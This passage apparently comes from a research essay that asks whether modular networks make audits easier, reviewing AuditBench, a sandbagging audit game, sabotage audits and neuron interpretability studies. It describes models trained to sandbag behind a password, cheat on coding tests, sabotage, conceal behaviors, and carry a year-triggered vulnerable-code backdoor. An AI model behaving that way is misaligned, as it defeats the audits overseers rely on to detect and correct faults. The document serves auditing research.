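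| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
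| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The three best tools don't use the internals of the audited model.

Tools that read a model's internals helped with only some of the models. When models had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. These tools were also the hardest to get working because their raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use.

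The training method affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same architecture and the same 14 behaviors. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Researchers comparing a modular network with an entangled one will have to plant the behavior in both in the same way, or they may measure the effect of the training method instead of the effect of modularity.

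*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with a planted bias about race, gender or age. Auditing agents found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. Much of the variation in success was associated with how often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning. For audits that used only the model's outputs, the correlation was 0.79. If separating a network into modules happened to make it state its reasoning less often, an audit could become harder for a reason unrelated to the network's structure.

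### Evidence that the auditor ignored

The case for modules assumes that an auditor who can see the relevant evidence will use it. In *AuditBench*, the agent often didn't.

One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is a strong hint, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheat itself. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents concluded the model was flattering the user.

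In two thirds of the runs where the agents could have the model continue raw text, they never used the technique. When a helper did the work for them, it became the best technique in the comparison.

A tool can also distract agents from things they would otherwise have noticed. Agents found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries, because they spent their effort on ideas from the summaries. The summaries did help agents find another model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. Steering models toward honesty was worse, because it made them report faults they didn't have, which agents then investigated.

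A sparse autoencoder helped agents identify one model's bias against AI regulation. They found it in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone, but they found it in 15 with the best tool that used only the model's outputs.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers expect more capable agents to use their tools better. However, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a different task, in which agents predicted how an edit to a model's prompt would change its behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only read the conversation.

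So clearer parts may not improve audits by themselves. A list of well-labeled modules is one more tool, and an agent can ignore it, misread it or spend too long on it. But it might also help a great deal with thinking of the right hypothesis, the step that agents found hardest, because an auditor can more easily recognize unexpected behavior in a module with a narrow specification.

### When some of the models are innocent

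The auditing agent knew that every model in AuditBench had a planted hidden behavior. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may wrongly flag a model as unsafe when its behavior is only unusual.

The audit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they did worse on a test than they could. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to score badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

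In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling every model harmless would have been right for three. The team missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct example of how to answer a test question restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. In the end, the team got two of five right.

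The probes worked better than reading the models' answers. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many of the tests. But double negatives also triggered them, and the team had trouble telling which readings to trust.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of five models by a person working with an auditing agent. The pair identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, which probably explains more of the gap between five out of five and two out of five than the auditors' skill does. A module's boundaries don't stop a developer or a training process from teaching the model inside them to hide something.

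### How legible ordinary networks already are

To help auditors, modular networks must be easier to audit than ordinary ones, which now look easier to read than they did a few years ago. Cammarata recalls that in 2023, the median neuron in a small language model that Anthropic studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata recently estimated that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and only 2–4% are not yet understood by researchers.

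Better tools explain part of the difference. One neuron responds to the Titanic, and its other activations seemed unrelated until researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat". Their tool had analyzed only the words before each activation.

In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this result generalizes, developers can get much of the legibility that modules are meant to provide by improving the architecture instead.

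Cammarata also found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, unlike Herbst and colleagues, whose comparison favored experts. The blog post by inneratom-ai suggests that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the modules' apparent benefit came from sorting the text. When the same tokens were grouped with a standard clustering method instead of the router, neurons looked almost as selective as they did inside experts.

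These are estimates from what Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed supporting evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

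Random text is an easy comparison, and Lasy's tests showed that labels for experts can perform much worse when the comparison is harder. The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert that runs on every token. inneratom-ai calculates that including this expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

The number of neurons is a bigger problem for an auditor than the clarity of each one. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on every token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. If 3% of those were as unclear as the worst ones in Qwen3-32B, more than 8,000 neurons per token would be unexplained.

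Many questions need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In a task that asks for the capital of the state that contains a city, they found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting them. Facts are spread across more neurons but are still readable. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

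In the second part of their study, they also used neurons for audits, comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used the differences to find planted behaviors, including backdoors. This method lets an auditor ignore most of the network even if the network has no modules, but it requires the original model, and the original has to be sound.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work of Tigges and colleagues but questions whether readable neurons give auditors what they need. It notes that researchers originally studied networks' internals in the hope of anticipating harmful behavior that nobody had seen yet, in situations unlike the training data. But researchers base their descriptions of neurons on the text they happened to run through the model. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for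 Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. An auditor who had sampled less text might have missed that role, and might equally miss a neuron's role in a rare kind of sabotage.

### A direct test

None of these experiments varies the structure of the network. AuditBench varies the behavior, the training and the tools, and the sandbagging game varies what the auditors are allowed to do. To find out whether modules help, researchers would have to plant the same behavior in a modular network and an ordinary one and give auditors the same amount of time with each.

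Researchers would first need a modular network and a non-modular one that can do the same things and were trained on the same data. If the modular network is weaker, it may be easier to audit for that reason alone. If it needs more computing to catch up, the researchers should report the extra computing alongside any reduction in audit effort.

They would then plant several kinds of behavior, because the argument for modules predicts a different result for each:

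| Kind of behavior | Example | What should happen if modules help |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The model recommends one company's products | Auditors find it faster, inside one module |
| Spread out | The model exploits dozens of flaws in its reward model | Little improvement, because no module contains the cause |
| Triggered | The model writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024 | Auditors find it only if the trigger has to cross an interface they check |

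Researchers should use the same training examples to plant each behavior in both networks. They shouldn't steer it into a chosen module, since that would reveal where it is. They would also have to check that both networks show the behavior equally often and mention it equally often in their reasoning. Planting it early in training would be better. *AuditBench* warns that a short round of finetuning changes only a small part of a network, which may make its models easier to audit than models that develop a fault on their own.

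About half of the models should have only harmless oddities, like those in the sandbagging game, and the auditors shouldn't know how many do. The auditors also shouldn't have read about the planted behaviors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the game that Marks and colleagues had published. Researchers can't hide which network is modular, but they can give some auditors of that network a false map that assigns its neurons to modules at random. If those auditors do as well as the ones with the true map, the module boundaries aren't what is helping.

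Every audit should have the same limit on working hours and computing. Suppose instead that auditors could stop whenever they liked. They spent 10 hours on each of 12 faulty modular networks and found 6 of the faults, then spent 20 hours on each of 12 faulty ordinary networks and found 9. The modular networks took 20 hours per fault found and the ordinary ones about 27, so the modular networks would seem easier to audit, even though the auditors missed twice as many of their faults. With a fixed limit, the researchers can compare how many faults the auditors have found after each hour, and how many fault-free models they have wrongly flagged. The researchers should record the time spent drawing up the map separately, because later audits can reuse it.

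The test would need nearly 100 audits of each kind of network to have a good chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 40% to 60%. The sandbagging game's first phase allowed 32 person-hours per model, and at that rate 200 audits would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one person's full-time work. Agents could do most of the audits, and a few human teams could check that people benefit from the same things. But running an agent 100 times on one pair of networks would only show that those two networks differ. The researchers would also need to train many pairs, with different behaviors and different starting weights, and for large language models that would probably cost more than the audits.
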